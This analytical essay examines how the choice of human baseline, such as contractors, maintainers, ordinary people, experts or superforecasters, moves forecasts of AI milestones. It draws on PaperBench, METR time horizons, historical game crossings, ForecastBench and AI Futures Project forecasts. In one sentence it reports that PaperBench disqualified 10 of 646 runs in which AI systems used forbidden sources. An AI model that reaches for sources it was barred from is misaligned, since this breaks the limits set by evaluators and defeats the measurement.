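The doctoral researchers' score of 41.4% covers only three papers, and papers differ greatly in difficulty, so the score does not show that AI still trails the researchers. GPT-5.5 scored 57.1% on one paper and 1.5% on another. It averaged 55.6% on its three best papers and 6.3% on its three worst. Chen and colleagues make a similar mismatched comparison when they set an earlier agent's 21% on all 20 papers beside the human 41% on three. A fair comparison needs the AI's average on the same three papers, with the same grader. The original study mostly used OpenAI's o3-mini as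 the grader, while Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.4.

### What to do on a limited budget

A tester who can't afford hundreds of month-long attempts can measure people on a few long tasks. With so few tasks, the result depends heavily on which ones the tester picks, because an AI often either always succeeds at a task or always fails. On METR tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An AI that always succeeds at exactly half of the eligible tasks and always fails at the rest would have a three-in-eight chance of scoring either at most 20% or at least 80% on five tasks picked at random.

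Measuring people on a few long tasks is a useful way to check estimates. If an organisation has estimated times for 50 long tasks, it can pick five at random and pay people to do them. If they take twice as long as estimated, the organisation has reason to correct the other 45 estimates, or at least to publish a wide range for them.

Another option is to split a long task into parts and time people on each. The 32 steps of The Last Ones fall into nine milestones, and a different expert could attempt each milestone. But adding up their times could overstate how long one person would need for the whole task, because each newcomer has to read the instructions and get familiar with the task. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings of people at work and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, this preparation often took between a quarter and three-quarters of the time.

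Splitting a long task into milestones also removes much of what makes it hard, such as deciding what to do next and coping with earlier mistakes. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task. If its failures were independent, an AI that passes each of nine milestones 90% of the time would pass all nine in a row only 39% of the time.

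Splitting the grading into parts does less harm than splitting the task. PaperBench divides its 20 papers into 8,316 requirements that a submission either meets or doesn't, and combines the results in a weighted average. This gives credit for unfinished work, but writing the requirements took several weeks per paper, with help from one of the paper's authors. An expert then needs tens of hours to grade a single attempt. An AI grader costs about $66 per attempt but is less accurate. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, also generate the grading criteria automatically. This makes it easier to add papers, but people check the standard at fewer points.

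PaperBench awards some marks for code that looks correct but has never run successfully. A milestone that requires an AI to "replicate a research paper" should therefore specify whether 41% of the marks is enough.

Using only tasks that a program can score avoids the cost of graders but leaves out most ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues rated METR's longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or a need to coordinate with others. The average was 3.2 out of 16, and they thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of the same length, AI's success rate was about eight percentage points lower for each extra point. People may find messy work harder too, but a horizon measured on tidy tasks probably overstates how well AI would do on messy ones.

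Records of past projects are the cheapest source of data on how long people take. Timesheets and code histories already exist for work that took months, which no tester could afford to commission. But they mostly describe insiders who already knew the project, so they give much shorter times than METR's contractors would. Dates in a code history show how many days passed but not how many hours anyone worked. Organisations keep better records of projects they finished than of those they abandoned. An AI may also have seen a past project's results. PaperBench forbids AI systems to look at the original authors' code, yet its developers disqualified 10 of 646 runs for using forbidden sources.

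Despite these faults, records are well suited to forecasting whether an employer could replace its current staff, because they show those people working with their usual tools and knowledge. A tester who plans ahead can avoid the worst problems by asking a company to log the hours worked on its projects from now on, including projects it later drops, and by testing only models whose training ended before the projects began.

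## How long AI has taken to pass from ordinary to best human performance

The human range on a task, such as programming, is the distance between beginner or ordinary performance and the best human performance. Whether a milestone is defined by a median person or a top expert hardly affects a forecast if AI crosses this range in months, but can move the date by decades if the crossing takes decades. According to *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a question on an internet forum, the width of the range also determines how long people will have between AI that can affect the economy and AI that could threaten human existence.

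### Village idiots, Einstein and rocket cars

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) that the range of human intelligence is narrow. He drew a long scale with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein all near the low end, whereas in everyday life, he wrote, intelligence seems to run only from the village idiot to Einstein. He reasoned that the two people have brains with the same parts and differ at most by minor genetic adjustments, while a chimpanzee's brain has a very different design.

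*Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a 2017 essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, explained what the argument in Yudkowsky's essay, which contains no timetable, could mean for forecasts. An AI that reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030 might reach the level of an ordinary person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's level the next day.

In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues that the similarity of human brains does not imply that AI will cross the range of human ability quickly. Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, some of which can barely move. If a car is slow because its fuel tank is broken, a mechanic can fix it in an afternoon, because nearly all the design work is already in the car. Someone whose first home-made car reaches two miles an hour could be two centuries of work away from a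 rocket car. People of low ability may likewise have a good design with faults, such as harmful mutations, whereas an AI at the same level has a poor design.

In *The range of human intelligence*, AI Impacts also argues that the range of human ability is wide. It mentions a Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, in which a third of entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. It also cites a 1957 study which found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. But AI Impacts concedes that this variation is little evidence about the pace of AI, because mutations would make people differ in ability however hard it was to design a better brain.

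The similarity of human brains and the differences in people's scores therefore can't settle how long AI takes to pass from ordinary to best human performance, so the remaining evidence is the record of past cases. Yudkowsky has since written that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein, though he still considers that time a small part of AI's 75-year history.

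### Six crossings

AI Impacts (2020) published estimates for chess, Go, draughts, StarCraft (a computer game) and ImageNet (a test of recognising objects in photographs). It also has a study of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from images of the back of the eye.

| Task | Lower human level, and when AI reached it | Upper human level, and when AI reached it | Years between |
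|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Highest human rating, 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Best player, 2017 | Over 30 |
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | World champion, 1994 | About 38 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | High professional, 2018 | About 20 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below eye specialists, 1996 | Eye specialists, 2016 | 20 by these dates, though the study says about 10 |
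| ImageNet | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

Chess has the clearest scale, the Elo rating, which ranks players by their results against one another. Ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 1500 for an average player, 2200 for a professional and 2882 for the human record. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts with a 1957 program rated around 800 and ends with Rybka 1.2, rated 2902 in 2006, an average gain of about 43 points a year. At that steady pace, AI would have needed about 33 years to get from the average player's level to the top, including 16 after reaching professional level.

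Aysja Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* covers only the top of the human range, since an untrained person can't diagnose the disease at all. It estimates that specialists detect 82% of cases and correctly clear 95% of healthy eyes. A 1996 program detected 88.4% and cleared 83.5%, so it missed fewer cases than the specialists but raised more than three times as many false alarms. Google's 2016 system detected 97.5% and cleared 93.4%. Johnson says AI took about ten years to cross this range, but the study's dates are twenty years apart.

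### ImageNet's seven people

The three-year figure for ImageNet depends on the scores of seven people. The task is to choose among 1,000 categories, such as breeds of dog, with five guesses per photograph. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) bases the untrained level on five people, a mix of AI Impacts staff and friends, who worked without a time limit. They got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, got 84.7%.

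The trained level comes from Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, who tested two people in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Both had learned many of the categories and practised on a few hundred images. One mislabelled 5.1% of 1,500 photographs, and the other 12.0% of 258. AI Impacts used the better result as its upper level, and a Microsoft system beat it in 2015 with an error rate of 4.5%.

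Because there are so few people to compare against, the duration depends on which one is the standard. GoogLeNet, a 2014 Google system, mislabelled 6.8% of the photographs that the first annotator labelled and 5.8% of those that the second labelled. It did worse than the first annotator but better than the second, though both were trained. If the second had been the standard, the crossing would have taken at most two years.

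The upper level may also be too low. AI Impacts points out that sorting ImageNet photographs isn't a popular human activity, so nobody knows what a talented person could achieve with long training. The annotators practised on a few hundred images, far less training than the decades chess champions put in. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project inspired by AI Impacts, treats the 5.1% error rate as average human performance and calls a program superhuman when it makes half as many errors, which happened in 2017. If a dedicated specialist could have done that well, AI would have taken five years to cross the range instead of three.

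The 2015 date is fairly secure because Microsoft reached 3.6% by December of that year, which is outside the margin of error on 5.1%. With 1,500 photographs, that margin is about 1.1 percentage points, so the earlier 4.5% result could have been chance.

### Other starting points and finishing lines

Estimates of how long AI took to cross the human range in Go depend heavily on the human level chosen as the starting point. Slate Star Codex counts twenty years from programs that lost to children, even when the children played at a heavy disadvantage, to one that beat a champion. It also counts six months from the time when no program had won a fair game against a professional to March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1. This second figure is the relevant one for comparing a professional with the champion. For comparisons that start with a beginner, Grace (2020), *Time for AI to cross the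 human performance range in Go*, gives more than thirty years, although her early data are informed guesses by a Go programmer and a Go website.

The time chess programs took is also shorter when measured from a later start. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the program that led the Swedish computer rating list in 1984 was rated 1631, slightly above the average player. Another program had passed the best humans by 2005, a span of 21 years. However, the list begins in 1984, so a program may have reached average strength earlier.

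The end points are just as debatable:

- In chess, Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov would give 40 years instead of 49. AI Impacts rejected it because winning one match doesn't prove that a program is stronger overall.
- In draughts, the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer. As AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) records, Chinook never defeated him.
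- In limit hold 'em, a form of poker, *AI Performance on Human Tasks* counts 18 years from a better-than-average program in 1997 to an unbeatable one in 2015. But a program had beaten a team of six professionals by 2008, which would make it eleven years.

The estimate for StarCraft has problems at both its start and end points. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) starts with the computer opponent built into the 1998 game, which had information that a human player wouldn't have. It ends with AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that beat two professionals at the sequel, StarCraft II, in December 2018. Scientific American reported that critics considered those matches unfair. Korzekwa (2020) labels this end point "superhuman" in a table, but "high professional" is more defensible.

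### Effort and changes of method

The length of a crossing in years also doesn't measure how much work went into it. Christopher Strachey wrote the first draughts program in his spare time, whereas a Google subsidiary paid for AlphaGo and supplied its computers. If a task needs 200 person-years of research, four people will take fifty years and a hundred could take two. A slow crossing in a neglected field is therefore weak evidence that a crossing will be slow in a field that receives billions of dollars.

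Chess programs improved partly because computers got faster. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, estimates that each doubling of computing power adds 30 to 60 Elo points to a chess program. If computing power doubled every two years, it would double about 24 times in 49 years, adding roughly 700 to 1,500 points. Programs gained about 2,100 points, so the rest must have come from better software.

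In other fields, a new method ended a long period of little progress. The retinopathy studies that Johnson cites from 2007, 2013 and early 2016 did no better overall than the 1996 program, though they used different images. Then Google applied deep learning, which trains large neural networks on many examples, and overtook the specialists. Most of the improvement came at the end, so an average rate of improvement over the twenty years is misleading.

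ImageNet has the opposite problem. AlexNet was also a deep learning system, so the three-year period begins just as that method arrived and leaves out the slower work before it. AI Impacts estimates that image classifiers had taken more than 14 years before that to reach the level of an untrained person. By contrast, the first complete chess program may have played at beginner level from the start.

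The Slate Star Codex essay considers one explanation, that human brains are built for tasks like seeing and poorly suited to chess. If so, ordinary people are near the bottom of the possible range in chess but much higher in vision, where the best person has less room to outdo them. The essay's author found driving hard to fit into this account because it relies on vision and movement, yet in 2017 automated cars seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.

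In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman chess within a day of playing against itself. That was only the training time of a single system, which its developers could build only because of decades of earlier research. A forecast has to include the time until somebody builds such a system.

### Are crossings since 2023 faster?

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that recent systems have repeatedly gone from well below an expert baseline to matching or exceeding it in one to two years. Progress in chess and Go was much slower. But the paper compares AI systems with experts, and few recent benchmarks have tested both ordinary people and experts on the same questions.

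The experts OpenAI recruited scored 69.7% on GPQA Diamond, and the benchmark's original experts scored 81.2%. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 39% on GPQA. OpenAI's o1 passed the first group of experts in September 2024, 18 months after GPT-4's release. Three months later, in December 2024, o3 passed the second group with 87.7%.

The lower human level on GPQA, that of skilled non-experts, is useless as a starting point because it was slightly worse than random guessing. AI had therefore reached it before the benchmark existed. The results can show only that AI took less than two years to get from GPT-4's level to that of the experts.

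MMLU has a more usable lower level, the crowd workers' score of 34.5%, which GPT-3 had already beaten in 2020 with 43.9%. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, leading models had passed 90% by 2025, just above the expert score of 89.8%. Moving from the crowd workers' level to the experts' therefore took up to five years, or slightly longer if a model before GPT-3 had also beaten the crowd workers. The upper level is imprecise because the expert score is an estimate and 6.5% of the questions have errors in the answer key.

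The International Mathematical Olympiad ranks its contestants, so its medals mark several levels of human performance. Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver standard in 2024 with 28 points out of 42, and the gold standard in 2025 with 35. These scores understate the improvement, because in 2024 experts had to translate the problems into formal language and the computers ran for days, while in 2025 the system worked in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. However, the questions change every year, so the scores are not directly comparable. The contest also covers only the top of the human range, since even the weakest medallist is far better at mathematics than the median adult.

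Recent crossings are also likely to look fast for a statistical reason. Any crossing that began and ended between January 2023 and October 2026 must have taken less than four years. Slower ones that began then are still unfinished, so they don't appear in a list of completed crossings. Benchmark developers add to this effect by choosing questions that current AI fails but may soon answer, and by moving on to other questions once AI succeeds.

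Driving has taken longer, and AI may still not match the best human drivers. According to the Slate Star Codex essay, automated cars were already better than the worst drivers in 2017. In 2026 Britain's Department for Transport accepted that Waymo's cars outperform the average driver, but not that they had clearly reached the standard of a careful and competent driver.

The evidence supports an estimate of roughly one to five years for AI to pass from ordinary to best human performance on tests with clear questions and answers. It doesn't establish that the pace changed in 2023, since AI took only three years on ImageNet a decade earlier. It also doesn't justify assuming the same pace for driving or for research projects that last months.

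### From single tasks to broad ability

A milestone such as "better than the best human at most tasks" combines many tasks, and AI begins to pass from ordinary to best human performance on them at different times. Grace argues that combining narrow skills wouldn't make general performance change much faster. An invented example with three tasks supports her argument.

| Task (invented) | AI reaches ordinary level | AI reaches best human level | Years |
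|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2020 | 2040 | 20 |
| B | 2030 | 2033 | 3 |
| C | 2038 | 2042 | 4 |

If a milestone requires all three tasks, AI reaches the ordinary level in 2038 and the best level in 2042, a gap of four years. If it requires any two, the dates are 2030 and 2040, a gap of ten years. For a fixed list of tasks and a fixed share that AI must pass, the gap is never shorter than the shortest time AI takes to go from ordinary to best on a single task, or longer than the longest. For example, if every task takes at least three years, AI must reach the best level on any given number of tasks at least three years after it reaches the ordinary level on that many.

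The example also explains how AI can seem to stay near human level for a long time. Between 2020 and 2042, AI performance is always within the human range on at least one task, although two of the three crossings are quick. There is no single answer to how long AI took to cross "the" human range in this period. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes a related objection to graphs of AI progress: a curve of rising intelligence makes sense only if intelligence can be ordered along a line.

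The rule about gaps does not cover tasks that nobody has measured, and most of the well-documented cases are games. A reader of Grace's 2015 essay objected that the best chess players are much better trained than beginners, as well as possibly more intelligent, so chess ability could vary widely even if people differed little in general intelligence. To isolate general intelligence, a researcher would have to compare people with equal training, and use AI systems without special training for the task. This matters less for forecasts about jobs, because employers pay for the combination of talent and training.

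Grace suggested how general AI might cross the range from ordinary to best human performance faster than chess programs did. From the weak correlation between brain size and intelligence, she made a very rough estimate that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300 Elo points at chess, at least five times as much as doubling a chess program's computing power. If AI improved that steeply with size, more hardware could move it through the range quickly. But a doubled brain would be about seven standard deviations above the average, far outside the data behind the correlation, and Grace treats the question as open. AI Impacts adds that past crossing times would be a poor guide if AI systems began to improve themselves rapidly, because research would no longer proceed at the speed it did in the decades when people wrote the chess programs.

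## How the choice of baseline moves a forecast date

In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would match the best human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger compared both predictions with data on AI's progress. Silver and Cowen disagreed by about a decade, although they had the same task and the same people in mind. If one had written "the best forecasters" and the other "human forecasters", readers might have attributed the whole difference to the definitions.

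Two forecasters can disagree about how fast AI is improving, what might slow it down and which evidence to trust, as well as about which people count. Better evidence on the effect of the comparison class comes from a single source that dates two human levels at the same time and by the same method, because most of the other disagreements then cancel out. The gap that remains still depends on the pace of progress:

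gap between the dates = distance between the two human levels ÷ speed at which AI covers it.

The number of years that a stricter comparison class adds to a forecast depends on the assumed pace of AI progress. If progress were five times faster, a gap in ability that would have taken five years to close would take one.

### Shane Legg's two levels

In December 2025, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave "minimal AGI" a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and expected "full AGI" three to six years after it, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. A minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. A full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034.

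Legg's definitions change both the tasks and the people AI is compared with. Most people never compose a symphony, so full AGI adds new kinds of work and raises the standard for the old ones. Forecasters could isolate the effect of the comparison group by keeping the task fixed, for example by asking when AI will compose as well as a typical music graduate and when it will match the best living composer.

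His test for the lower level is also stricter than the word "minimal" suggests. The system has to pass every typical cognitive task, and teams with full access to its workings must then search for months without finding a weak point. Such a search would find a weak point in almost anyone. A definition that accepted median performance on most tasks would give an earlier date for the lower level, and so a longer wait between it and full AGI.

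### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach a series of milestones with increasingly demanding comparison classes: an automated coder, which can replace a company's programmers; a superhuman AI researcher, which can replace a staff of the best researchers; TED-AI, which matches top experts in every field; and superintelligence.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives dates for an automated coder, assuming development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

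| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three use the same definition and the same basic model, yet their medians differ by more than two years. Kokotajlo also gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, a little over a year after his median for an automated coder. He made both forecasts on the same day, but the milestones again differ in the type of work, programming or research, as well as in the people the AI is compared with.

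The difference between two medians is also not a forecast of the time between two events. In Halstead's forecast, the gap between an automated coder and TED-AI could be a few months or more than ten years. According to the longer text of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, he capped the gap in his simulations at two, five or ten years or left it uncapped, with equal chances, and set a minimum of six months in a quarter of cases.

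The project's dates changed sharply in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by forecasting that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. They also cite a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in around a year, or about late 2027, if AI can set off runaway progress by improving software alone.

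If these forecasts are right, the milestones could fall so close together that the choice between a company's programmers and the best experts in every field would move a date by only months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz saw the same evidence but was less convinced, and in *Quickly, There’s No Time* he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%. He also quotes Lifland, who said his median for that milestone had moved from about 2030 to 2027. New evidence thus moved Lifland's date by about three years while the comparison class stayed the same, a larger shift than the gap between Kokotajlo's two milestones.

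### From a median researcher to the best

Two dates in the November update come closer to differing only in the people used for comparison. They concern "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. In August, Lifland estimated that the best researcher's taste was about four times as valuable as the median researcher's, and Halstead estimated 4.35 times.

In November Lifland and colleagues kept only those runs of their model in which AI was speeding up progress as much as METR's figures implied. In the median run, AI's research taste matched a median researcher's in September 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher, which requires taste at the level of the best researchers, was February 2027, only about five months later.

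That gap is so short because AI speeds up its own development in the model. A simpler calculation, which extends the recent trend in research taste without further acceleration, gives July or September 2027 for the same milestone. These dates are later partly because the simpler calculation usually starts from a lower level of taste. The full model also gave later dates when the forecasters required AI's contribution to have been small in May 2026, because AI's influence had grown more slowly in those runs than in most others. The forecasters published in a hurry and warned of possible errors, so the five-month figure is best read as an example of how acceleration can shrink a gap.

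### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys could provide good evidence on comparison classes because they ask many people about several milestones at once, but their most famous pair of dates doesn't. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform human workers at every task, and 2116 for the "full automation of labor". They read the second milestone as also requiring the economy to put the machines to work. Whether or not respondents read it that way, it doesn't require better surgeons or programmers than the first, so the 69 years between the answers can't measure the effect of a stricter human standard.

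The gap is also unstable. The previous survey, a year earlier, covered the same milestones and had medians of 2060 and 2164. That gap was 104 years, 35 years longer than in the later survey.

Sarma and colleagues add that framing the same definition differently can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. A survey comparing novices, typical workers and the best humans would therefore have to keep the rest of the question identical. It could ask separately when AI will write a working phone app faster than a beginner, a typical professional and the best programmer in the world, specifying the same app, tools and budget each time. If it described a simple app for the beginner and a complicated one for the best programmer, differences in the answers would again reflect the task as well as the comparison group.

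### Human tiers on a capability scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab derived its dates from test results instead of asking people for predictions. It used a method from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that uses scores from many benchmarks to estimate each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale. The Lab entered groups of people as additional models. It then fitted a straight line to the estimated capabilities of the three best AI models at each date and calculated when the line reached each group's estimated capability.

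| Human tier | Position on the scale | Human scores used | Date AI reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 | 2 or 3 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 4 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 3 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 2 | October 2027 (projected) |

(The number for the average person is unclear because the Lab lists a score from a trivia test that it also says it removed.)

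Defining a milestone by the average person gives a date almost five years earlier than defining it by a top performer. Half of that gap is the step from domain expert to top performer, which covers two points on the scale and takes 29 months. The two earlier steps cover about one point each and take 14 and 15 months. The line rises by roughly 0.8 points a year throughout. The Lab also places a committee of domain experts at 2.97, which AI would reach at that pace about six months after matching a single expert.

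The top performers' position on the scale rests on two scores of 90%. The best player on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken, scored one of them. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored the other on the hardest part of the MATH benchmark. The Lab gives a 95% confidence interval of May 2027 to March 2028 for the date, but this leaves out uncertainty about where top performers belong on the scale. If their true position is half a point higher or lower, the date moves by about seven months, which is more than the five months between October 2027 and either end of the interval. The projection also extends well beyond its data, since GPT-5, the strongest model in the database at the time, stood at 2.81.

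The tasks also change between tiers here. No benchmark on the Lab's list has scores from more than two of the four tiers, so the scale has to connect most groups through the AI models that took the same tests. The Lab calls for average people to take hard tests and experts to take easy ones.

The Lab removed eight benchmarks, such as tests of common sense, from its main analysis because they are easy for people and hard for AI. When it includes them, the average person ranks above both the skilled generalist and the domain expert. On that scale, AI would match experts before it matched ordinary people.

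Much of this reversal comes from missing data. Average people mostly took common-sense tests and did well, while generalists mostly took hard science tests, such as GPQA Diamond, and did badly. When the Lab assumed that generalists and experts would score 100% on tests where average people scored above 90%, most expert groups moved back above the average person. The average person's position still looked too high, probably because no average people had taken the hardest tests.

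The reversal is partly a statistical accident, but it also comes from leaving out tests that are easy for people but hard for AI. Those are the tests on which AI reaches the level of an average person late. Leaving them out makes sense for comparing scientists with other scientists, but it means that "December 2022" is the date when AI matched the average person on technical and scientific tests. Someone who wants to know when AI could match an average person's common sense would need a different date.

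### Parity with the public and with superforecasters

Forecasting is one of the few skills for which researchers have tracked AI against both members of the public and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) on the same kinds of question. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks all three for the probability of future events, such as whether a swimmer will still hold a world record next month. It scores them with a version of the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, with perfect predictions scoring 0 and a constant answer of 50% scoring 0.25.

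In autumn 2024 the median public forecast was second on the leaderboard, behind the superforecasters. By October 2025 it had fallen to 22nd, with many language models above it. At that time, Bastani and colleagues reported scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model. They projected from the trend that AI would catch up with superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval of December 2025 to January 2028. A later update, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, gave the same month, with an interval of January 2026 to November 2027.

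AI seems to have matched superforecasters slightly early. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for news, combines several language models and has another model review their reasoning. If AI reached parity in July 2026, it took about 9 to 21 months to go from the public's level to that of superforecasters, depending on when in the year before October 2025 it passed the public.

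The upper date is less certain. "Indistinguishable" means that the test found no clear difference, which doesn't show that none exists. The superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, and the newest AI systems haven't answered any of the same questions, so the comparison depends on statistical adjustments for question difficulty. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

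Earlier signs of parity had already reversed. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports one case, in which four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one still did in April, after more questions had been settled. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. One superforecaster quoted in its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* predicted that, with enough systems tested, one would eventually pass by chance.

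Half of the benchmark's score comes from questions on prediction markets and similar sites, where the current market forecast is a strong starting point. In 2025 one leading model mostly copied that forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous critique, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had clearly beaten the market price they were given, after adjusting for the number of attempts. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest. AI systems and superforecasters may therefore score similarly on these questions partly because both stay close to the market.

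The superforecasters' score is also a group baseline. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 results objected that they compare one AI with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any particular member. AI may therefore have passed the typical individual superforecaster some time before it caught up with the group.

The forecasting site Metaculus provides a second pair of dates. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models would overtake its community of users by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by mid-2027, a gap of a little over a year. The first date came slightly too early. As of May, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, standard models were approaching the community's forecast but remained far from the professionals. (The community's forecast combines the predictions of all users, so it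 is a much higher bar than a typical user.)

These results cover standard models without special forecasting software, and AI has advanced faster with such software. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI won Metaculus's seasonal tournament for the first time on 5 September. Other AIs finished second and fifth, with people third and fourth. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that standard models are about six months behind the specialised systems. On that estimate, allowing specialised software in a definition would bring the date forward by about six months, nearly half as much as changing the baseline from the professionals to the community.

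Changing the questions can also matter, even when the human comparison group stays the same. Forecasters told Astral Codex Ten that AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Someone who includes those questions in the milestone can't yet give a date for parity.

### When the reference worker is faster

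The effect of the comparison class on a time horizon can be calculated directly. Suppose an AI has a horizon of *h* hours when contractors supply the human times, and its horizon doubles every *d* months. If the times come instead from a worker who does the same tasks *k* times faster, a task that took a contractor *h* hours takes *h*/*k* hours, so the AI's horizon shrinks to *h*/*k* hours even though the AI is no worse than before.

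To reach a given number of hours on the new measure, the AI has to make up a factor of *k*. Each doubling makes up a factor of two, so

delay = *d* × log₂(*k*).

The length of the milestone cancels out, so the delay is the same for a one-day milestone as for a one-month milestone, as long as *k* and *d* don't change.

METR's maintainers worked 5 to 18 times as fast as its contractors, and about 10 times as fast overall.

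| How many times faster | Doublings needed | Delay if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Delay if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 9 months | 16 months |
| 10 | 3.3 | 13 months | 23 months |
| 18 | 4.2 | 17 months | 29 months |

Kokotajlo used a doubling time of four months in the AI Futures Project's April 2026 forecast, while seven months is closer to the average since 2019.

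The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports panellists' predictions of when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. In May 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Reaching eight hours would take about 1.4 more doublings, so at four months per doubling, AI would reach the milestone in about October 2026. Measuring the eight hours by a maintainer's working time instead of a contractor's would move the date to between about July 2027 and March 2028.

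The panel's own dates were later and further apart. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among members of the public. Here, uncertainty about the pace affects the date more than the choice between a contractor and a maintainer does.

The required success rate affects a forecast date about as much as the choice of worker, so a forecast that specifies a maintainer also needs to specify the success rate. Requiring 80% instead of 50% makes a horizon four to six times shorter, which delays the date by 2 to 2.6 doublings, or 8 to 10 months at the faster pace.

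The calculation assumes that the maintainer's advantage is the same on long tasks as on short ones. It may well be smaller on long tasks, because much of it comes from already knowing the code, and a contractor on a month-long project has time to learn it. If maintainers were only twice as fast on such projects, the delay would be one doubling. The extra doublings would also take less time than in the table if progress speeds up, as the AI Futures Project expects, and more if it slows down.

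### What a median of 2050 can't tell

The same survey by the Forecasting Research Institute produced one of the most distant prominent dates for AGI. Its definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each. The system is compared with people's performance in 2025, and running it may cost at most five times as much as equivalent human labour. The median expert expected such a system in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

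Subtracting one forecast date from another doesn't show how much the baseline matters. The 2050 forecast, which uses the 90th percentile, is 22 years later than Legg's 2028 forecast for minimal AGI, which uses ordinary people. But the AI Futures Project gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, even though TED-AI has to match top experts, who are better than the 90th-percentile professional. Comparing that forecast with 2050 would imply that raising the standard from the 90th percentile to top experts makes the milestone arrive more than 20 years earlier.

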